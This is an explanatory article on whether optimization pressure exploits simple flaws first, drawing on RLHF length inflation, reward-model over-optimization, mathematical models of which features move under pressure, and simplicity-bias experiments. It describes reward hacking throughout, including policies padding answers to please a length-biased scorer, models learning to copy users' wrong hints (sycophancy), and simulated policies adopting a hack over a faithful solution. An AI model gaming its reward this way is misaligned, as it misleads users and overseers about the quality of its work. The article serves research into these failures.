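# Does optimization pressure exploit simple directions first? Evidence from adversarial examples, shortcut learning and reward hacking

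## What the question means: proxies, pressure and kinds of simplicity

A proxy is a measurable score that people optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for learning. AI developers depend on proxies throughout training because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Optimizing an imperfect proxy hard enough may raise the score without serving the goal. This observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made it about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

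Goodhart's law does not specify which part of a proxy fails first. One answer is that optimization exploits simple flaws first, because they are easy to learn, find or use. Another is that an optimizer exploits whichever flaws raise the score most for the effort, and that simplicity matters only when those flaws happen to be simple. The evidence comes from image classifiers, language models in training and reward models, and researchers in these fields use "simple" to mean different things.

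### A chatbot and a score that rises with length

Chatbot developers encounter Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, on their choices. The most common kind of reward model predicts the probability that a text was the preferred one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chatbot being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (its internal numbers) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy for the goal, which is what users would want on reflection.

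Suppose the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. This is a common flaw, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the correlation between reward and length from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. The answers people choose tend to be longer, so a network trained on those choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Not every reward model has the flaw, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) covers some that developers trained to have no length bias.

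Suppose a policy writes four equally correct answers to one prompt, of 100, 200, 300 and 600 words, and a reward model gives one point per hundred words. The simplest optimizer, best-of-N selection, draws N answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. Here it returns the 600-word answer without changing the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and it does so by means of a gradient. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes with respect to every number one could adjust. Together the slopes point in the direction of fastest increase, and a gradient step is a small move that way. In the form that Lambert gives, the update to the weights θ is proportional to

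A × ∇ log π(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer. The second factor is the change in the weights that makes the answer more likely. The first, the advantage A, measures how much better than average the answer scored, and a negative A makes the answer less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes the advantage by comparing answers to the same prompt: it subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. The four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3, so their advantages come to about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The policy shifts toward the longest answer and away from the two shortest, though all four are equally good.

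The effect is large in practice. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two open chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, against a public reward model. On the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, the larger model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The smaller model did improve on Arena-Hard-Auto, so whether training helped it depends on which benchmark one trusts, and benchmarks are proxies too. A further run suggests that the extra words were mostly unnecessary. When Li and colleagues scaled each reward down according to the answer's length relative to its group, the larger model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with an average of 1,178 tokens.

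Lambert calls this kind of failure over-optimization and distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfit model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimized policy scores better on the proxy for new prompts as well as old ones, but those higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the goal.

### How hard an optimizer pushes

Optimization pressure is how far a search or training process moves inputs, outputs or behavior toward a higher proxy score. For a policy, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy before training. This is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Many RLHF setups subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its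 starting point.

A common formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N selection and the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for four samples, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. The formula is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the exact divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

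Even an exact divergence does not reliably indicate danger. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting policy, while a large change may pass through regions where the scorer is accurate. Some proxies also don't fail at all. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, its values are wrong but it ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, however far the optimization goes.

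Where a proxy does fail, the amount of pressure can decide which failure appears. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms, which it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant, and the length-loving reward model can illustrate each of them:

- Regressional: score and quality correlate imperfectly, so the top-scoring answer is usually worse than its score suggests.
- Causal: length and quality go together only because something else produces both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest informativeness as the common cause. Selecting on length then yields longer answers that are no better.
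- Extremal: strong optimization leaves the range in which the correlation held. Raters may have compared answers of 200 to 500 words and never seen one of 5,000.
- Adversarial: the policy manipulates the score, for instance with text aimed at the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their own experiments too weak for this.

The extremal mechanism makes "first" ambiguous, because a proxy can look sound under weak optimization and then fail abruptly under strong optimization. The first failure that weak optimization produces may not be the one that does the most damage later.

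### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that pressure exploits simple directions first covers at least three claims. They concern different optimizers acting at different times.

The training claim is about how a model develops flaws. Training makes a network rely on simple features of its input even when more complex ones would also fit the data, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A feature is any property of the input that the network can use, such as the grass behind a cow in a photograph. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in training but is not what the designer wanted the network to learn. In the chatbot example, the reward model learns to score texts by length because length is easier to extract than correctness.

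The attack claim is that when someone freezes a trained model's weights and searches for a change to the input that causes an error, the model fails first along simple directions. A direction is a change to an input, or to the model's internal activations, that can be written as a vector. Most of the evidence concerns images, where an adversarial example is an image altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed.

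A policy trained on a flawed reward may have several ways to raise the reward without serving the intended goal. The exploit claim is that the policy adopts the simplest of these first.

A network can have simple directions of attack even if no training process has favored simple features. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random weights. They proved that one gradient step, which moves the input in a straight line, is usually enough to flip the sign of the output. The step's length is about the input's length divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions, so with 10,000 dimensions it is about one percent of the input's length. An untrained network has learned no shortcuts, so this weakness must come from the geometry of high-dimensional functions.

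The training claim can also hold when small attacks are much less effective. Adversarial training, the standard defense, trains a model on inputs that an attacker has already perturbed. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyzed it in linear regression with separate core and spurious features. When the perturbation's size was limited by its ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, the defense increased the model's reliance on the spurious features. With the ℓ∞ norm, which caps the change to each coordinate, this happened only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. By contrast, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features when the data are only moderately biased. Together, the two analyses show that resistance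 to small attacks and freedom from shortcuts are separate properties, and that improving one can worsen the other.

The exploit claim is separate for a more mechanical reason. An attacker who has the reward model can follow its gradient to any string of text, however odd, but a policy learns only from the scores of answers it has written. A reward model may therefore have a flaw that is simple by every measure, and that an attacker finds at once, but that the policy never uses. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports cases where the policy does not exploit a short string that an AI judge often accepts, because the policy rarely produces it. Conversely, the proxy might be a hand-written answer checker with a bug. Simplicity bias cannot explain the bug, because no network learned the proxy, but a policy could still adopt the easiest way of triggering it first.

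### What "simple" can mean

All three claims depend on the word "simple", which has at least six meanings in this literature. Four of those meanings describe the function a network computes.

A function can be simple because it is linear in the input, meaning that it adds up the input's components with fixed weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how close a network comes to this. They fit a polynomial to the network's output along the straight line between two data points, then sum the degrees of the polynomial's terms, weighting each by the size of its coefficient. A low total means that the output is nearly linear along that path.

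A function can be simple in the sense that it has low frequency, meaning its output varies slowly as the input changes. *SimBa* (2024) measures this by splitting the function into waves and averaging their strengths, weighted by frequency.

A network can be simple in the sense that it is essentially a function of a low-dimensional projection of its input. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define simplicity bias this way in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They show that when one direction separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer relies mainly on that direction, even if any number of more complex features would have made it more robust.

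"Simple" can also mean having a short description. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as data compression. A model's score is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus N times the bits it wastes on each label, where N is the number of training examples. Lower scores are better. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.10 bits per label, and a better rule takes 600 bits and wastes 0.05. The shortcut has the lower score until N reaches 500/0.05, or 10,000 examples, and the better rule has the lower score after that. On this account, the preference for simplicity gives way once there is enough data for the better rule's savings on labels to outweigh its longer description. The description length also depends on the learner, since knowledge built into an algorithm shortens some descriptions and not others.

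In the fifth sense, a direction is simple if the data vary a great deal along it, so that the feature is large compared with its surroundings. The scale of the spurious features in Moayeri and colleagues' analysis is an example. In the sixth sense, an output is simple if the policy already produces it readily. This is the sense that matters in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

These kinds of simplicity often go together. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews work on Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. In these functions, compressibility, the number of logical operations in a formula and the density of decision boundaries correlate well.

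The linear and frequency senses of simplicity can conflict sharply on images. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) built sets of 10,000 small training images in which one wave pattern, added or subtracted, gave the label, and noise filled every other direction. A weighted sum of the pixels recovers the label whatever the wave's frequency, so the task is always linear. Large image networks fitted the training images almost perfectly but did well on new images for only some of the waves. Logistic regression, a linear method, did better. Pooling layers, which merge neighboring pixels, caused much of this unevenness, and when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed them, performance evened out across frequencies. A rapidly oscillating wave is thus simple in the linear sense but complex in the frequency sense, and the network's architecture strongly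 affects which sense matters.

Length is a well-known example but a poor test case. A reward that rises with length is linear in the word count, depends on one dimension and has a short description. Answers vary widely in length, and any chatbot can write longer ones. Longer answers also earn more reward. A policy that becomes wordier is therefore consistent with every meaning of "simple", and equally with the rival view that optimizers exploit whatever raises reward. Only experiments that vary these properties separately can decide between them.

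Simplicity also doesn't guarantee quality. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of attempts to explain why neural networks generalize, notes that classical theory proved a link between generalization and the simplicity of whole classes of models. Newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual models, for which no such link has been proved.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

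*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives an explicit version of the view that optimization pressure takes the easiest route. According to its Proxy Compression Hypothesis, information is lost when developers reduce a many-sided goal to a single score. Different behaviors then receive the same score, so the scorer may not distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one. Reinforcement learning pushes policies into these blind spots because, in the survey's words, high proxy reward there is "computationally cheaper". The policy and the scorer also adapt to each other over repeated training rounds, which can stabilize a blind spot instead of removing it. Length is the survey's standard example of a "survivor feature", one that the score still captures after losing subtler qualities such as conciseness.

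This hypothesis joins two of the claims above. Wang and colleagues hold that length survives because a single score can represent it easily, which is a version of the training claim. They also hold that policies amplify length because it is easy to generate, which is a version of the exploit claim. Either could be true without the other. Wahi adds that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur, since a single number can preserve the full ranking that a task needs. The hypothesis also needs a measure of how easy something is to generate that does not depend on what the policy ended up doing. Otherwise, no experiment could contradict it.

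### What would refute each claim

The clearest evidence against the training claim would be networks relying on a complex feature as often as a simple one when the two predict the label equally well and differ only in complexity. If networks switched to the complex feature with more data, that would refute only the strong version of the claim, that they always rely on the simple feature. The account of Marty and colleagues predicts such a switch. The test needs artificial data because the simple feature in natural data may also be the more reliable one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that most earlier measures of the bias rely on carefully controlled datasets.

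One can test the attack claim by finding, for each of many inputs, the smallest change of any kind that causes an error and the smallest that does so along directions marked as simple beforehand. If the simple directions regularly require much larger changes, the claim is false for that model and that meaning of "simple". This holds even if changes along a simple direction can also cause errors, because the claim is about which direction does so first.

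To test the exploit claim, an experimenter would leave several loopholes open to the same policy, rank them by complexity before training, and record the order in which the policy starts to exploit them. The claim fails if the policy regularly exploits a more complex loophole first because it earns more reward. The claim is most likely to become circular when "simple" means easy for the policy to produce, because any exploit looks easy to produce once training has made it common. The experimenter therefore has to measure that ease on the policy before training begins.

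## Mathematical models of which feature moves first

A simple model of optimization gives a testable prediction about which features move first. It treats the policy as a list of possible answers with probabilities and describes only how those probabilities change as pressure grows. It predicts that the average of any feature moves at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the proxy, a measure of how strongly the two vary together. Simplicity therefore speeds up a feature only if it makes the feature vary more among the policy's answers or gives it more weight in the proxy.

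### Reweighting by the proxy

Suppose an optimizer can choose any distribution over answers and exactly maximizes the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence. The solution has a known form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point:

p_t(y) = p_0(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Z(t).

Here p_0(y) is the probability of answer y before training, r(y) is its proxy score, and Z(t) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The pressure t is one divided by the coefficient on the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger t. If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^t.

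To find how fast an answer gains probability, take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to t. The derivative of log Z(t) is the average score under the current policy, E_t[r], which gives

dp_t(y)/dt = p_t(y) · (r(y) − E_t[r]).

An answer gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses it otherwise. Now let f(y) be any feature of the answer, such as its length. The feature's average is the sum of p_t(y) · f(y) over all answers, and only the probabilities change with t. Multiplying the last equation by f(y) and summing gives

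dE_t[f]/dt = E_t[f · (r − E_t[r])] = Cov_t(f, r).

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the same identity and applies it to both the proxy and the true value. The proxy rises at a rate equal to its covariance with itself, which is its variance. Variance is never negative, so the proxy never falls. If the true value has a negative covariance with the proxy over some range of t, it falls throughout that range. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for gradient training. If a reward model gives the starting policy's answers nearly equal scores, both proxy and true reward rise slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

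When the proxy is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's covariance with it is the feature's weight times its variance. The feature's speed therefore doubles when its weight doubles and quadruples when its standard deviation doubles. Comparing a shift in words with a shift in points of quality requires a common unit, and one choice is each feature's own standard deviation. For small t, the shift in these units equals the feature's correlation with the proxy times √(2·KL), so the feature that correlates best with the proxy moves first.

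For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a fraction p of answers, the variance is p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues apply this formula to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If a policy almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so optimizing the reward amplifies agreement very little, even if agreement earns a higher reward.

Simplicity can affect either a feature's weight or its variance. If the training claim is right and reward models learn simple features more readily, those features will tend to have large weights. A feature that is simple in the sense that the policy already produces it readily will tend to have large variance, at least until nearly every answer has it.

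### A worked example: quality and length

Suppose the proxy is r = q + 0.3·l, where q is an answer's quality and l is its length relative to the average. Before training, q and l are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, respectively.

Quality has more than three times the weight of length, but its variance is only 0.25, compared with 9 for length. The covariance with the proxy is 0.25 for quality and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for length. Exponential reweighting shifts the mean of a Gaussian and leaves its spread unchanged, so average length rises by 2.7t and average quality by 0.25t at every t. In standard deviations, the shifts are 0.9t for length and 0.5t for quality, so length moves faster on either scale.

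Now let the true value be q − 0.01·l², meaning that readers tolerate small departures from the usual length and dislike large ones. The average of l² is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 9 + (2.7t)². Relative to the start, the true value changes by

0.25t − 0.01 · (2.7t)² = 0.25t − 0.0729t².

This gain peaks at about 0.21 when t is near 1.7 and falls to zero by t = 3.4. The KL divergence is t² times half the proxy's variance, or 0.53t². It is about 1.6 nats at the peak and 6.2 when the gain reaches zero (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The proxy rises by 1.06 for every unit of t both before and after the peak, so its curve doesn't show when the gain starts to fall.

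The simplicity of length is not an input to the calculation. An intricate flaw, such as a fallacy that only an expert would notice, would move just as fast if it had the same weight and standard deviation as length. If the policy's answers were all of similar length, with a standard deviation of 0.3, length would be as simple as before, but its covariance with the proxy would be 0.027, about a ninth of quality's.

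### The Price equation and trait hitchhiking

A feature can also move when it has no weight in the proxy, if it tends to accompany something that does. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) study how training amplifies or suppresses traits that the reward does not target. They describe this effect with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

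In this use, the population consists of pairs of a prompt and an answer, and each pair has a trait score s. A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by some ratio ω. Probabilities must still sum to one, so the average of ω under the old policy is one. The new average of the trait is then the old policy's average of ω times the new score. Subtracting the old average, and writing the new score as s + Δs, gives

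ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs],

where T is the average trait. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when answers with more of the trait gained probability. The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the score of one and the same answer. For a trait that anyone can read off the text, such as agreement with the user, transmission is zero, because the text has the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, whose internal representations change during training.

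For a small step of exponential reweighting, ω is roughly one plus the product of the step size and the answer's advantage. The selection term is then the step size times Cov(r, s), as in the earlier result. The Price equation is more general because ω can come from any update, including one that changes an answer's probability for reasons unrelated to its reward.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a policy small enough to enumerate, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They trained it with 2,000 GRPO updates. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. They also gave some actions a trait that correlated with quality to a chosen degree but never affected the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, although the rewards were identical in every setting. If no action had the trait,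 its covariance with everything was zero and it could not spread. Likewise, an exploit that never appears in a policy's outputs cannot spread, however much reward it would earn.

Soubki and colleagues then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. The prompt included a user's suggested answer as a hint, but the reward depended only on correctness. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the training condition, and a control condition had no hints. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints, and compared how often it chose a given wrong option when that option was the hint and when another option was. The measure is zero for a model that ignores hints and one for a model that always copies them.

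At the end of training, hints had almost no effect in the no-hint condition or when they were correct 10 or 25 percent of the time. One of three runs at 50 percent accuracy, and two of three at both 75 and 90 percent, ended up following nearly every wrong hint. Copying a letter is presumably easier than doing the sum, but copying a hint that is right 25 percent of the time scores no better than guessing among four options, so ease was not enough for the shortcut to spread. The hint's accuracy did not determine the outcome either, since one of the three runs at both 75 and 90 percent did not end up copying nearly every hint.

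The summed Price estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over runs. The Price equation is an identity, so the close match shows only that samples of about a thousand answers per step were large enough to estimate both sides. It is not evidence that anyone could have forecast the change, because calculating ω requires the policy after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore call the equation an accounting mechanism.

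Their final experiment comes closer to a forecast. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school math problems and tracked 15 internal features, which they found with a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once). Before training, they chose five features that correlated positively with correct answers, five that correlated negatively and five with correlations near zero. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, which removed the transmission term. Features with a positive initial correlation generally rose, and those with a negative correlation generally fell. Most of the movement happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, but accuracy kept improving after that. The initial correlations predicted the direction in which features first moved but gave little indication of how far they would eventually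 move.

### Gradient training favors common outputs

Actual training does not reweight answers exactly. In the simplest gradient model, each output has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Exact reweighting changes each logit in proportion to the output's advantage. A policy-gradient step, averaged over all possible samples, changes it in proportion to

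π(y) · A(y),

the output's probability times its advantage. The extra factor gives common outputs a further head start. Suppose two outputs earn the same above-average reward and have probabilities of 10 and 1 percent. Exact reweighting keeps them at ten to one however strong the pressure. Gradient training at first raises the more common output's logit ten times as fast, so the gap widens.

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, proved in a 2026 post that this gap keeps growing whenever the two outputs share the highest reward and some other output earns less. The group also simulated a choice between doing a task faithfully, which worked on 80 percent of tasks, and a hack that always worked. When the two started out equally likely, the policy learned the hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the faithful solution first and switched to the hack only with more training.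 Without sampling noise, the policy in this model always reaches the highest-reward solution eventually, so the starting probabilities affect only which solution it learns first and how long it takes to reach the highest-reward one. With small samples, runs from the same starting point diverged depending on which outputs were sampled in the first few steps.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give conditions under which a flaw in the reward hardly matters. In their model, each output has a vector of features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. They prove that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of outputs to which the starting policy gives a low enough probability, training on either reward produces nearly the same policy up to a chosen time T. This probability threshold shrinks exponentially with T. With feature vectors of length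 one and the largest possible reward error, a starting probability below about 5 in 10 million guarantees that the two policies stay within 1 percent of each other until T = 1. Doubling T lowers the threshold to 2 in 100 billion. Higher starting probabilities may also be harmless, but the theorem does not cover them. Because the threshold approaches zero as T grows, the theorem does not rule out harm from a rare exploit if training goes on indefinitely.

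In the same analysis, an output with a mediocre reward can gain probability at first simply because it starts out more common than the best output, and training can then stall near it for an arbitrarily long time. Shang and colleagues conclude that some reward errors help, because scoring a mediocre output too low can speed up progress toward the best one.

### How the order changes under pressure

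The covariances at the start of training are enough to predict small movements, but predictions of large movements can be badly wrong because the covariances change as the policy's answers change.

The example of quality and length is the mildest case of this. At t = 0, the covariance between l² and the proxy is zero, because unusually long and unusually short answers are equally common and cancel out. Anyone who measured covariances on the starting policy would find that true value rises with the proxy and would see no harm from length. The harm appears only once the average answer has become longer.

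Rare flaws can also overtake common ones. Suppose a proxy adds 0.5 points for a flaw found in 30 percent of answers and 2 points for another found in one answer in a thousand, and that the two flaws occur independently. The common flaw starts to spread about fifty times as fast, because its variance is so much larger. But exact reweighting multiplies the odds of each flaw by the exponential of t times its bonus, which gives the following shares of answers:

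| Pressure t | Common flaw, bonus 0.5 | Rare flaw, bonus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 54% | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 75% |
| 6 | 90% | 99% |

An audit at t = 1 would find one flaw getting worse and could easily miss the other. Shapira and colleagues describe a related reversal within a single trait. Even when sycophantic answers score lower on average and weak pressure reduces sycophancy, strong pressure can increase it if a few sycophantic answers have extremely high rewards.

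A similar covariance result holds for best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues prove that it changes the average of a feature by N times the feature's covariance with u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the original policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. The scores matter only through how they rank the answers. As N grows, u^(N−1) approaches zero for all but the top-ranked answers, so the change depends increasingly on which answers are in the upper tail of the scores.

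Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward model's scores are Gaussian within each group. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if correct answers have the higher mean. With very many samples, the group with the larger variance supplies the top score. Accuracy therefore rises and later falls when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

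N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the formula gives about 7 samples. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2, it gives about 270,000. Yano and colleagues offer the formula as an approximate scale, not the exact peak, but it shows how much can turn on a small difference in spread that a comparison of averages would never reveal.

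### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The difference matters when a proxy is the sum of true value and error, because strong optimization pressure selects outputs with extreme scores, which can come from a high true value or a large error.

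El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study selection that keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m. In their simplest cases, the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. To pass, an output of true value 1 needs an error of at least m − 1, while a worthless output needs an error of at least m. The question is how much that one-point difference helps:

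- With exponential error, it multiplies the chance of passing by the same factor at every high threshold. The average true value rises and then levels off.
- With Gaussian error, the factor grows with the threshold, so selection increasingly favors good outputs.
- With power-law error, the factor shrinks toward one. In a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, where the chance of an error above x falls as x^(−2.5), the good output is 5.7 times as likely to pass at m = 2 but only 1.03 times as likely at m = 100. The average true value rises at first, then drops back to where it would be without any selection.

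Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty does not remove this danger. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true value. The proof moves a small probability c/x onto outputs that score above x, which adds at least about c to the average reward, however large x is. The KL divergence is at most about c/x times the logarithm of how rare those outputs were. In a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence goes to zero as x grows. For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is x^(−3), and take c = 10. With x = 1,000, the policy produces such outputs 1 percent of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With x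 = 1 million, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the true value is light-tailed, such policies gain essentially nothing in true value over the starting policy, which is what Kwa and colleagues mean by catastrophic Goodhart.

Their positive result has stricter conditions. The true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, the proxy's distribution is continuous, and the true value has no upper limit. They also prove two results for selection above a threshold, again assuming independence. The average true value returns to its starting level if the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. The average grows without limit if the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit.

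The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in practice and mostly didn't find them. The scores that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately Gaussian. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find a better one, and the two reward models they examined are weak evidence about current ones. Bounding the reward rules out the problem in principle, but a bound can distort the goal when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with financial returns.

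Light tails do not guarantee a gain in true value either, because error and true value are seldom independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains the declines in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. In their example, the true value is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 for outputs whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value. But the most extreme scores come from large errors, which only middling outputs have, so strong selection brings the average true value back to zero. Dependence can even make lighter tails worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs a case in which selection drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

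### What the models leave out

These models treat outputs as separate items, but a network computes all its outputs with the same weights. In Shang and colleagues' equations, the change in an output's logit depends on its own advantage and on the advantages of other outputs with similar features. Training could therefore make a rare exploit more likely before the policy has ever sampled it, by reinforcing outputs with similar features. This increase would appear in the Price equation afterwards, but the covariance between the exploit and the reward would not predict it. Shang and colleagues' theory covers a single prompt with fixed features, whereas a network's features change as it learns.

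The claim that an absent trait cannot grow is also less clear-cut when sampling is finite. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so a trait is rarely completely absent, and the practical question is whether it appears in training. Each arithmetic run by Soubki and colleagues used 12,800 answers. A behavior with a steady rate of one in a thousand would appear about 13 times in such a run, and one with a rate of one in a million would probably never appear. Geodesic warns that its toy models do not prove that language models will show the same effects.

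The largest omission is how the proxy gets its weights. The worked example assumes that length has a weight of 0.3, but covariances can't explain why a trained reward model would give it that weight, or why it would rely on length when a more complex feature predicted human preferences equally well. Both depend on how training selects among features.

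## Training experiments with an easy and a hard feature

To find out how training selects among features, researchers build a dataset in which two features predict the label, train a network on it, and test the network on inputs where the features disagree. In most of these experiments the network relies on the easier feature, as the training claim predicts. But this preference changes with the network's activation function, the optimizer and the amount of data. A feature is also often easy because it is large in the input, not because the function needed to extract it is simple.

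### Digits stacked on photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made each image by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a color photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, and a GoogLeNet given only the photographs classified 95.4 percent of them correctly.

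Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on the pairs, then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that this half no longer predicted the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were replaced, but their answers and confidence didn't change noticeably when the photographs were, because they had learned to ignore the photographs.

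Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature, whose values are positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one piece. A feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. The researchers gave networks one linear feature and up to 249 banded ones, all perfectly predictive, and the networks used only the linear one. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks with the same amount of data learned the bands and reached 100 percent accuracy, so the bands were not too hard to learn.

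In one version of the experiment, the linear feature was right only 95 percent of the time and the banded features were always right. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95 percent on new data. Their training accuracy was 98 to 100 percent, so they presumably memorized the exceptions instead of learning the bands. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

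A network that relies on one feature also has a small margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Its margin does not grow with the number of features, d, whereas the margin of a classifier that used all d features would grow like √d, because an attacker would have to change many features at once. Shah and colleagues confirmed this weakness with universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that cause errors when added to many inputs. For one network trained on the stacked images, 99.3 percent of the perturbation's magnitude fell on the digit's pixels. On the synthetic data, three kinds of network had nearly the same universal perturbation, which would explain why an attack built for one model often works on another.

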